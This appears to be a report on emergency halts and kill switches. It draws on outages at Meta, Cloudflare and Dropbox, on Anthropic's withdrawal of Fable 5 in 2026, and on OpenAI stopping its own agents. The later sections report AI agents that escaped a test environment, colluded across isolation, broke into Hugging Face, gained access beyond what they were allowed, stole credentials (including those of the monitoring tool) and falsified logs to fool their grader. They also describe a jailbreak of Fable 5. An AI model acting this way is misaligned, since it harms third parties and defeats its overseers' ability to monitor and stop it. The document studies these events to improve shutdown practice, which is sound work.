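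*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) described an incident in which a circular dependency still got through. A bug made one of Twine's schedulers, the programs that decide what runs where, stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs was a data store that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler failed as well. Engineers could not undo the faulty change in the usual way, because that required the scheduler.

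Meta had released the change gradually, so it affected only one data centre. Engineers redirected users away from it, and most users had only a short outage. The engineers then used a tool from the Belljar suite, which can start a program without a working scheduler, to launch a temporary copy of the scheduler with the bad code turned off. This copy restarted everything else. Afterwards they moved the data store under a different scheduler to break the loop.

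The tool worked because Meta had built and tested it in advance. But automatic tests had run it far more often than people had, and engineers who rarely use such a tool may struggle with it under stress. Meta has since required the team to hold regular drills with it.

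## Cloudflare: an untested data centre and an untested kill switch

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that blocks attacks and delivers pages quickly, with data centres in more than 300 cities. In November 2023 a power failure took down a data centre that Cloudflare's engineers had only ever switched off in part. Two years later they used a kill switch on a kind of rule they had never tried it on, and websites accounting for more than a quarter of the company's traffic stopped working.

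### The part of the building that stayed on

Cloudflare's customers change their settings through its control plane, which consists mainly of a website (the dashboard) and an API. In 2023 the control plane ran mostly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. They continuously copied data to each other so that if one failed, the other two could carry on. The largest, PDX-04, belonged to Flexential, another company. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), by Cloudflare's chief executive, explains what happened when PDX-04 lost power on 2 November.

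Engineers had never tested the design by taking the whole of PDX-04 offline. They had taken each of the other two sites offline, and then both at once. They had also switched off the machines in PDX-04 that belonged to the high-availability cluster, a group of servers spread over all three sites.

The rest of the building housed Kafka, which passes log messages between programs, and ClickHouse, a database for analysing them. Neither ran anywhere else. Cloudflare had accepted that customers' traffic statistics would stop if PDX-04 failed, but it hadn't realized how much some services in the shared cluster depended on the two programs. Kafka and ClickHouse stayed on during the partial test, so it could not reveal these dependencies.

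Teams could release newer products to all customers without first moving them to the shared cluster, and any product they hadn't moved ran in PDX-04 by default.

*Worth Reading* (2023), a post on a networking blog, slightly overstated the case when it concluded that only a full disaster-recovery test uncovers such dependencies. A test like Meta's Belljar, which blocks everything a service has not listed as necessary, would probably have exposed the need for Kafka without switching off a data centre. But Cloudflare would have had to run it for every service in the cluster, whereas switching off PDX-04 would have tested them all together.

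### Forty-one hours

Work on the electricity grid cut one of the building's power supplies that morning. Flexential started its generators but did not tell Cloudflare. About three hours later an electrical fault shut down the remaining supply and all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted ten minutes but began to fail after four. Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that the door system had no battery backup, and that the night shift consisted of security staff and a technician who had been in the job for a week.

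| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November, 11:44 | Cloudflare lost contact with PDX-04 |
| 12:28 | Flexential first told Cloudflare that there was a problem |
| 12:48 | The generators restarted, but Cloudflare's circuit breakers turned out to be faulty |
| 13:40 | Cloudflare decided to move the failed services to its backup sites in Europe |
| 17:57 | These services were stable, and most customers could change their settings again |
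| 22:48 | Flexential confirmed that the power was reliable, and Prince told most of his staff to rest until morning |
| 4 November, 04:25 | All services were back, according to Prince |

Most of the control plane was thus down or unreliable for a little over six hours, and full recovery took almost 41 hours. It may have taken longer, because Cloudflare (2023) marked two more products as restored on its status page at 16:36 on 4 November, twelve hours after the official end.

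When the services came up in Europe, a flood of retried requests from customers' programs overwhelmed them, and engineers had to limit the traffic. Some newer products, including the service for uploading videos, had no fully tested recovery procedure, so engineers had to rebuild them at the backup sites during the emergency.

Restarting PDX-04 was slower still. The power had probably gone on and off several times, so nobody knew what state the servers were in, and engineers rebuilt all of them. Rebuilding the machines that hold the configuration for everything else took three hours. Each remaining server then took between ten minutes and two hours, and some could start only after others.

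Customers' web traffic kept flowing throughout, as Cloudflare had intended. But for much of six hours, customers could not rely on the controls to switch anything off, as also happened in Amazon's outage of October 2025.

### The second power failure

Prince promised a programme of repairs called Code Orange, which took priority over all non-critical engineering. Among other things, it required every finished product to use the shared cluster and have a tested recovery plan, and it included tests that took each main data centre completely offline. Engineers ran a "cut test" in February 2024, and services moved automatically to the remaining sites, as intended.

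On 26 March the same building lost all power again, this time because four of Flexential's switchboards failed. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, described the result, which compares with the first failure as follows:

| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and API | Mostly restored after about 6 hours | Normal after 7 minutes |
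| How services moved | Engineers moved them to Europe | Most moved automatically to the other Oregon sites |
| Sending logs to customers | Failed for most of the outage | Worked |
| Traffic statistics | Some gaps were permanent | Not fully restored until later that day |
| Restarting the data centre | "Roughly 72 hours" | About 10 hours |

More than 100 databases switched to other sites automatically. Fourteen products whose controls had been down for at least six hours in November were working within minutes. As Cloudflare had expected, the statistics failed because they still relied on one building. A few other services needed manual repairs.

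The 72-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Prince's earlier account, in which the entire incident lasted 41 hours. In November, Cloudflare took about 30 hours to restore full service once it had reliable power, including the night's rest. A 10-hour restart is still a large improvement, but it cuts the time by a factor of three rather than the seven that Cloudflare's figures imply.

### How much credit the test deserves

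The two events make about as good a before-and-after comparison as outages ever provide, because the same building lost all power both times. They leave little doubt that Cloudflare had become much better at surviving the loss of PDX-04.

It is much harder to say why the second recovery was faster. Between the two failures Cloudflare also bought a lot of server and network capacity, moved its databases and redesigned several products. The database work had taken more than a year, so some of it began before the first failure. The second failure was also easier to understand because engineers quickly knew that all the power had gone, whereas in November they heard nothing from Flexential for the first 44 minutes. Cloudflare might have recovered just as fast if it had made the same repairs but skipped the February test.

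The test did two things that the repairs alone could not. It gave engineers a prediction, which the real failure largely matched, and it found a fault in the system that sends logs to customers. The Oregon copy of that system failed in February, but a copy in Amsterdam took over and customers noticed nothing. Engineers fixed the Oregon copy, and it worked in March. That fault is the clearest link between the test and the later recovery, although the Amsterdam copy would probably have protected customers anyway.

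Cloudflare now tests database failover every week. Like the other companies, it has published only its own account of how well this works.

### Dropbox pulls the plug

Dropbox, which stores people's files online, disconnected its main site to test its readiness for a disaster. The company kept the files in several regions, but the information about them, such as names and folders, depended mainly on San Jose, California, close to the San Andreas Fault. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) describes how engineers prepared for an earthquake.

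Dropbox began with ordinary failovers to another region, which it ran every three months from 2019. In May 2020 the program that ran the failover crashed halfway through, leaving Dropbox stuck between two regions and offline for 47 minutes. In response, a new team of seven ran failovers monthly, using a rewritten program based on the runbooks of Facebook's Maelstrom. By late 2021 a failover needed fewer than five people instead of 30.

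Each drill still interrupted the service for four to five minutes, down from eight or nine at the start of the year. Dropbox accepted these interruptions in order to practise. Five minutes is about 0.01% of a month, and a short drill that halts an AI system could interrupt users for about as long, provided the restart worked.

A successful failover did not prove that Dropbox could run without San Jose, because other services might still be using it. To find out, the team decided to unplug San Jose's network cables. It rehearsed in the Dallas area, where Dropbox had two less critical data centres, and began by unplugging one of them. Availability for users worldwide began to fall almost immediately, and the engineers reconnected the cables after about four minutes.

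The unplugged building housed the programs that connected Dropbox to Amazon's storage service, and servers in the second building repeatedly failed to reach them. Engineers had assumed that the two buildings were roughly interchangeable, much as Cloudflare had assumed that its services could run without PDX-04. Dropbox discovered its mistake in four minutes and could reverse the test by plugging the cables back in.

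A few weeks later the team unplugged both Dallas buildings for half an hour, and users noticed nothing. Losing only one building had done more damage because the servers still running in Dallas were waiting for the missing programs. A halt that reaches only some of a system's machines could cause similar trouble.

The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Move local services and any remaining traffic to other regions.
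2. Switch off the alarms and the software that repairs faults automatically.
3. Unplug the network cables.
4. Check that the machines are unreachable and that the service is healthy.
5. Wait 30 minutes.
6. Reconnect the cables, check again, and reverse the first two steps.

On 18 November 2021, staff did this at all three San Jose data centres. Dropbox stayed up for the full 30 minutes, although some internal services had unexpected problems.

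The test was convincing evidence that users' access to Dropbox did not depend on a hidden connection to San Jose. But it was gentler than an earthquake, because the servers kept their power and traffic had moved away beforehand. Dropbox's recovery plan also assumed that San Jose would stay up long enough for an orderly move, because the distant copies of its databases always lag slightly behind. An earthquake might not allow that. Hardson-Hurley and colleagues claimed that Dropbox could run "indefinitely" from another region. The company had done so for more than a month, but San Jose was still connected then.

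### The kill switch that broke websites

On 18 November 2025 an oversized settings file caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, listed more global kill switches among the remedies. Seventeen days later, one of the kill switches that Cloudflare already had caused another outage. Cloudflare (2025) published this sequence the same day:

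1. Engineers were protecting customers against a security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change let Cloudflare's firewall inspect more of each request, and they were releasing it gradually.
2. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger requests. Nobody needed it at the time, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules. It sends its order through a system that reaches every server within seconds.
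4. The tool used a rule of the type "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Engineers had used the kill switch several times before, but never on this type.
5. The servers correctly skipped the rule. A later piece of code then looked for the results of the second set of rules, which did not exist, and crashed.

Requests to the affected websites failed, and visitors saw blank pages. The fault hit customers who were still on Cloudflare's older software and used its standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The error had been in the old code for years, but the newer software, written in a stricter programming language, did not have it.

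The switch reached the whole network at 08:48 UTC, after about a minute. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and everything was working again by 09:12, 25 minutes after the incident began.

This case is more troubling than a switch that nobody had ever tried, because Cloudflare's staff followed a written procedure and the switch had worked before. It also stopped the rule, as intended. Google's red button had removed a faulty check without such damage, but an operator cannot assume from one successful use that every other use is safe. A drill would have to try the switch on each type of thing it can turn off and then check the rest of the system.

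Testing the kill switch would have taken little effort and no large exercise in production. If an engineer had applied the switch to an "execute" rule on one test server with the older software and the standard firewall rules, the first request would have failed. Such a test would have fit the advice of Yuan and colleagues to test error handling in small pieces first.

The analogy with AI is limited because Cloudflare's switch stopped too much, whereas an AI developer in an emergency would worry more about stopping too little. If the aim were to shut down a whole service, an extra crash might not matter until the restart. It would matter if the developer wanted to stop one model or group of agents and keep the others running. Staff who have seen a switch cause an outage may also hesitate to use it again.

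### Emergency access and slower changes

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the kill-switch failure, announced a second repair programme and admitted that in both outages the company's own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network failure can lock out the people who repair it. "Break glass" procedures give certain employees extra access in an emergency, but only a handful of people could use them, and only for a few tools. Getting access presumably took some of the 21 minutes between the alerts and the repair on 5 December, but Cloudflare has not published how many.

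The other main change was to release new settings in stages, as the company already did with new software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also blamed the December outage on changing settings everywhere at once.

Part of the repair work caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explained that engineers were automating the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program requested the list of addresses awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the database returned every customer-owned address range and the program began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges were gone. Google had once wiped servers worldwide after software similarly treated an empty list as meaning everything.

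Cloudflare said this outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03 UTC, which is an hour less. The company promised a circuit breaker that stops changes when they spread too fast or too widely. An order to halt an AI system would also have to spread fast and widely, so an operator with this kind of breaker would need a way to bypass it.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) said a system meant to improve reliability had hurt the company, and *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) said the same of the February outage. Two outages don't show that such systems do more harm than good, because nobody writes a report when a kill switch works.

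On 1 May 2026, in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company announced that the programme was complete. These are the changes most relevant to a halt:

- **Staged settings.** A system called Snapstone releases most internal settings gradually, watches for trouble and reverses a bad change automatically. Teams can use it for the type of switch that failed in December.
- **Emergency access.** Engineers now have backup ways to log in to 18 important services, along with emergency scripts. More than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026.
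- **Older settings as a fallback.** If a server cannot read new settings, it keeps the last ones that worked where possible.

The April exercise tested the step that had slowed both repairs, and it involved far more people than the handful who previously had emergency access. Cloudflare did not report how many of them got in, how long it took, or how quickly a kill switch now reaches the whole network when engineers need it immediately. Staged release would probably have confined the December crash to a small share of users, but it would also slow a halt. The fallback to older settings could weaken a halt too, because a server that failed to read the order might keep running on its old settings.

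Cloudflare seems to have avoided another global outage since then. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a review published on 13 November, listed only one major Cloudflare outage that year, the February failure. According to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*, a fault on 26 November kept a limited number of customers out of the dashboard but did not affect web traffic, and engineers released a fix within 36 minutes of starting to investigate. But before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, so seven months without one are weak evidence that the new safeguards work.

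## Anthropic: withdrawing a released model at short notice in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off everyone's access to two of its newest AI models after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic went further than the order strictly required because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. This was deliberate, unlike the Cloudflare case, in which a kill switch stopped more than the engineers intended.

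The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend their own systems. Customers used both models by sending requests to the servers that ran them, and never received a copy of either.

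### Ninety minutes or nine hours

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday 11 June. The next day went roughly as follows, in US Eastern time:

| Time on 12 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Officials first tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
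| About 1 p.m. | The government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| About 1:15 p.m. | Amodei joined the talks |
| About 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passed with the models still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | A written order arrived |
| About 10 p.m. | Users had lost access |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the only exact time, that of the order's arrival. The two times for Amodei come from a person close to the company, whose account to Politico was relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the 1 p.m. call and the 10 p.m. cut-off.

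The New York Times reported on 17 June that Anthropic's executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down. A summary of that report by Barnes and Volz, in *Anthropic Employees Concerned After Trump Administration Orders Removal of AI Models*, shows that this was the White House's demand. Anthropic missed that deadline, taking the models down about nine hours after the phone call and a little over four and a half hours after the written order. The title of OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* (2026) is therefore misleading.

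The two sides disagree about what came before the call. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

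They also disagree about where Amodei was. Officials said someone had told them he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". According to the person close to the company, Anthropic offered other executives in his place until he could join. The delay was little more than an hour, but it is the kind of problem Google tries to expose by barring managers from its drills. It is unclear whether any of the other executives had the authority to withdraw the models.

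Anthropic told its customers about the withdrawal the same day, in its statement and in a post on X that Mint reproduced in *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In both, it apologised for the disruption and confirmed that its other models would keep working. Neither gave a time for the cut-off, and there is no public record of an earlier warning to customers.

### An export rule as an off switch

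The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

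HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal bases for the controls. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company just by notifying it.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. A shutdown still seems to have been the aim. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei said the rule meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out.

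The letter's legality is still unsettled. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the question of whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. thezvi argued that the regulation concerns use in particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered the whole world. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

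Anthropic complied instead of going to court. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, cited the episode and called export law an awkward tool for the purpose, aicentral reported in *Thinking Outside the Box*.

### Was the danger real?

Officials believed the Amazon technique gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. One person familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or started on a fix.

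Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the result into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this was what people who defend software need from an AI model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported that more than 100 security experts wanted the order reversed.

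Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. In one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including much weaker ones.

A harmless demonstration doesn't prove that a safeguard would hold against a harmful request. thezvi, who thought the order foolish, proposed an experiment. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos 5 could exploit but weaker models could not, then see whether the technique got Fable 5 to help. No result from such a test is public. The published evidence favours the order's critics, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic gave the report. The government has not published a technical case.

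### What stopped and what kept running

Anthropic stopped access to the models, which is not the same as stopping the models themselves.

| Activity | What happened during the suspension |
|---|---|
| Use by customers | Stopped, though some US organisations got Mythos 5 back early |
| Use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred by the order |
| Use by Anthropic's American staff | The order allowed it, but Anthropic has not said whether it continued |
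| Stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Kept, since the same models later came back |
| Training of other models | Anthropic has said nothing about it |

The underlying model almost certainly kept running somewhere. During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in a few of the remaining cases the model might still give information, but too vaguely to help an attacker. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. It is hard to see how anyone could have done this without running Fable 5. Running it would not have broken the order, but someone who heard that Anthropic had "disabled" the models could easily have assumed they were off.

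Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds. Access must have stopped there too, because Anthropic later promised to re-enable it. Anthropic has not explained how the instruction reached the three companies, or whether anyone checked afterwards that no copy was still answering requests. It has also not said what happened to work in progress. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a long task) might have been halfway through changing a customer's files when its access ended.

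### An unplanned test

The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a popular hosted model worldwide in one evening. The technical work took no longer than the time between the written order and the cut-off. Some of that time went to calls with officials, and presumably to reading a kind of letter no AI company had received before, so the engineers may have needed only minutes. A halt drill would record when the engineers received the instruction and when the model last replied to a customer. Anthropic has not published either time.

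Anthropic probably took longer to decide to withdraw Fable 5 than to switch it off. If the technique in the Amazon report really had unlocked Mythos-level hacking, attackers could have used it for nine hours after the government's call. thezvi considered the request nonsense but thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards. His reason was political, but there is also a practical one. A mistaken shutdown does less damage if the company can restart quickly, and a company that has practised restarting knows roughly how much damage to expect.

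Anthropic's controls were also too coarse for the order, so the company could only cut off all users or none. By the end of June it was providing Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, so it did not need to check each user's nationality. Developers could prepare such controls in advance and test whether they can cut off a single customer, country or cloud provider without affecting the rest.

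In other ways this was an easy halt. Anthropic only had to stop one underlying model, which was not resisting, and customers could use its older models instead. Nobody had to search for leftover programs on other companies' machines. OpenAI faced a harder problem the following month, when its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### What customers lost

Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 remained available, and Fable 5 was already connected to it. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer certain blocked requests. The company could in principle have redirected all of Fable 5's traffic the same way, but it has not said whether it did.

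Customers with their own software apparently could not count on it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find any internal tools that called the suspended models and disable or reroute them. Companies also needed to check aliases, alternative names that can point to a particular model. For example, a program set to use Anthropic's newest model could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone choosing it, then failed on 12 June.

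No one has published a count of the customers whose systems failed. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but few companies could have rebuilt important systems around it in three days. Withdrawing a model that customers have relied on for a year would probably break far more systems.

Companies had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official whom thezvi quotes, said the restriction on the model left them less time to do so. thezvi also relays a report that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused. A halt ordered for security reasons can therefore weaken security elsewhere, and a live drill on such a model would do the same while it lasted.

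### A return in stages

The export controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was unavailable for slightly longer, and some Mythos 5 users regained access after two weeks.

| Date | What returned |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 for approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the three clouds to follow |
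| 20 July | Fable 5 became a permanent part of the more expensive subscriptions |

The first step came in another letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide by 3:30 p.m. on 1 July, so the restart took about a day once Anthropic had permission. Negotiations and work on the new classifier took up nearly all of the 18 days.

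After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and those requests went to Opus 4.8. Many subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they were to pay for it separately. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic extended their access to 12 July before settling on the arrangement of 20 July.

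A usage cap limits the surge of users returning after a restart, but Anthropic's cap probably had a different purpose. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. Anthropic has published no figures for the load on 1 July, and its other models kept running throughout, so the return is weak evidence of how an AI company would restart after switching everything off.

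## OpenAI: stopping its own agents and training runs, July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop AI agents that had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems. It had to notice the agents, stop them inside its own research clusters, take back the access they had gained, and check that no copy of the model was still running. A month earlier, Anthropic had only needed to cut off customers' access to Fable 5. OpenAI then paused much larger parts of its research, and did so again in September.

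The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded, so the timing of the halt is taken from OpenAI's technical report, published on the same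 day as METR's, 26 August.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI could have stopped the tests permanently at least twice before any agent reached Hugging Face's systems. On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages. The staff on call advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

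A week later the agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it crashed. On Sunday 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. OpenAI later explained that this also happened to delete the agents' messages, but that the people leading the incident response did not yet understand how important the messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the public internet.

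The July repair was a small halt followed by a restart, and the restart was the faulty part. The agents found another way out while the rebuilt service was running. Operators can restart a service after a power failure once the machines work, but after agents misbehave, operators also need to know why before restarting. Otherwise, similar agents get another chance to do the same thing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

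### From the escape to the last copy

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, early | Many of the agents' runs ended |
| 13 July, 00:50 | The remaining agents copied private source code from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in |
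| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Staff had reported all work with the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
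| 29 July | Staff had found one more version and shut it down |

Both 19 and 20 July can be called the date of discovery. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in there had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July it discovered that agents were misbehaving inside its own network, and on 20 July it learned that they had probably attacked Hugging Face.

These times give the following delays:

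| Step | Measured from | Measured to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agents reach the internet | Alert of 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| Decide and give the order | Alert | First runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Stop the rest | First runs stopped | Report that the model family was off | About 4 days |
| Confirm | That report | Last known version stopped | About 6 days |

Detection took the longest, at more than eight days even counting only from when agents obtained data from Hugging Face. By then the attack had been over for about six days, so even a perfect off switch would not have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI had first used it on 19 July. OpenAI also found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials on its own.

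It is unclear exactly what ended the attack, but OpenAI did not do so deliberately. METR found that a large share of two batches of agents, which had started at different times, stopped early on 12 July, but it did not know why. The attack wound down afterwards, but enough agents carried on to copy the source code most of a day later.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The 19 July alert reached OpenAI at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI has not said whether staffing affected its response. A company that drills only during office hours, as Netflix did with its experiments, would not learn whether staffing outside those hours affects its response.

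The first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, though OpenAI wrote that it stopped the tests "shortly after" investigating it. Staff must have spent some of that time on diagnosis, because the alert concerned unusual requests to an internal service and they only later connected it with ExploitGym. OpenAI has not published when they made that connection or when someone gave the order to stop, so outsiders cannot separate the time spent understanding the problem from the time spent deciding.

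The agents kept working in the meantime. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Three minutes before staff began to stop the runs, an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way. The exposure of the security tool's credentials should concern anyone designing a halt mechanism, because an agent with access to the monitoring might be able to stop it from detecting activity, and one with access to the control plane might undo a stop order. OpenAI did not report that its agents tried either on 19 July.

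### What counted as stopped

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that agents had started, closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. The company also cut its research test environments off from the internet, at least initially.

A halt needed to cover accounts and keys as well as running programs. Some of the activity on 19 July came from a different research model, whose agents found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Ending every run of the first model on 13 July would not have prevented this if those keys had remained valid.

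OpenAI also kept adding to what it had to stop. It began with one test, then included a family of models, and then models derived from the one mainly responsible. The report of 23 July that everything in the family was off was wrong. On 29 July staff found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, still in use. It handled little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. OpenAI has not explained how it found this checkpoint or how it established that there were no others.

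Logs may not be enough to confirm a halt either. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The agents were trying to deceive the program that scored their test, not people looking for leftover agents, but staff would still need records that agents can't alter, such as measurements of processor load.

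After OpenAI located the versions of the research model, it moved them to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This went further than Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, which left the stored model ready to be put back into service.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure whether to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a procedure that works like this:

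1. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. They pass suspicious cases on to automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
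4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false.
5. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets these targets, the order to pause comes within an hour of the monitoring system detecting a severe problem. If the rule had applied on 19 July and covered alerts from ordinary security tools, staff would have had to order a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

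The more important change is that staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it and decided they didn't have one. They would have struggled to call the June alert false, because they had already confirmed that the agents were using an internal service in unintended ways. The new rule also makes the decision easier for a junior employee on a Sunday morning, who no longer has to argue that the danger justifies interrupting an expensive experiment.

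The rule doesn't limit how long the pause itself may take or specify how staff should check that the activity has stopped. OpenAI hasn't published how often the alarm goes off or how often it is false. Too many false alarms could lead staff to clear them without much thought, which is why Netflix's engineers checked their automated findings by hand. But every false alarm that staff can't clear within 30 minutes leads to a real pause, and timing those pauses would give OpenAI some of the measurements that a drill provides.

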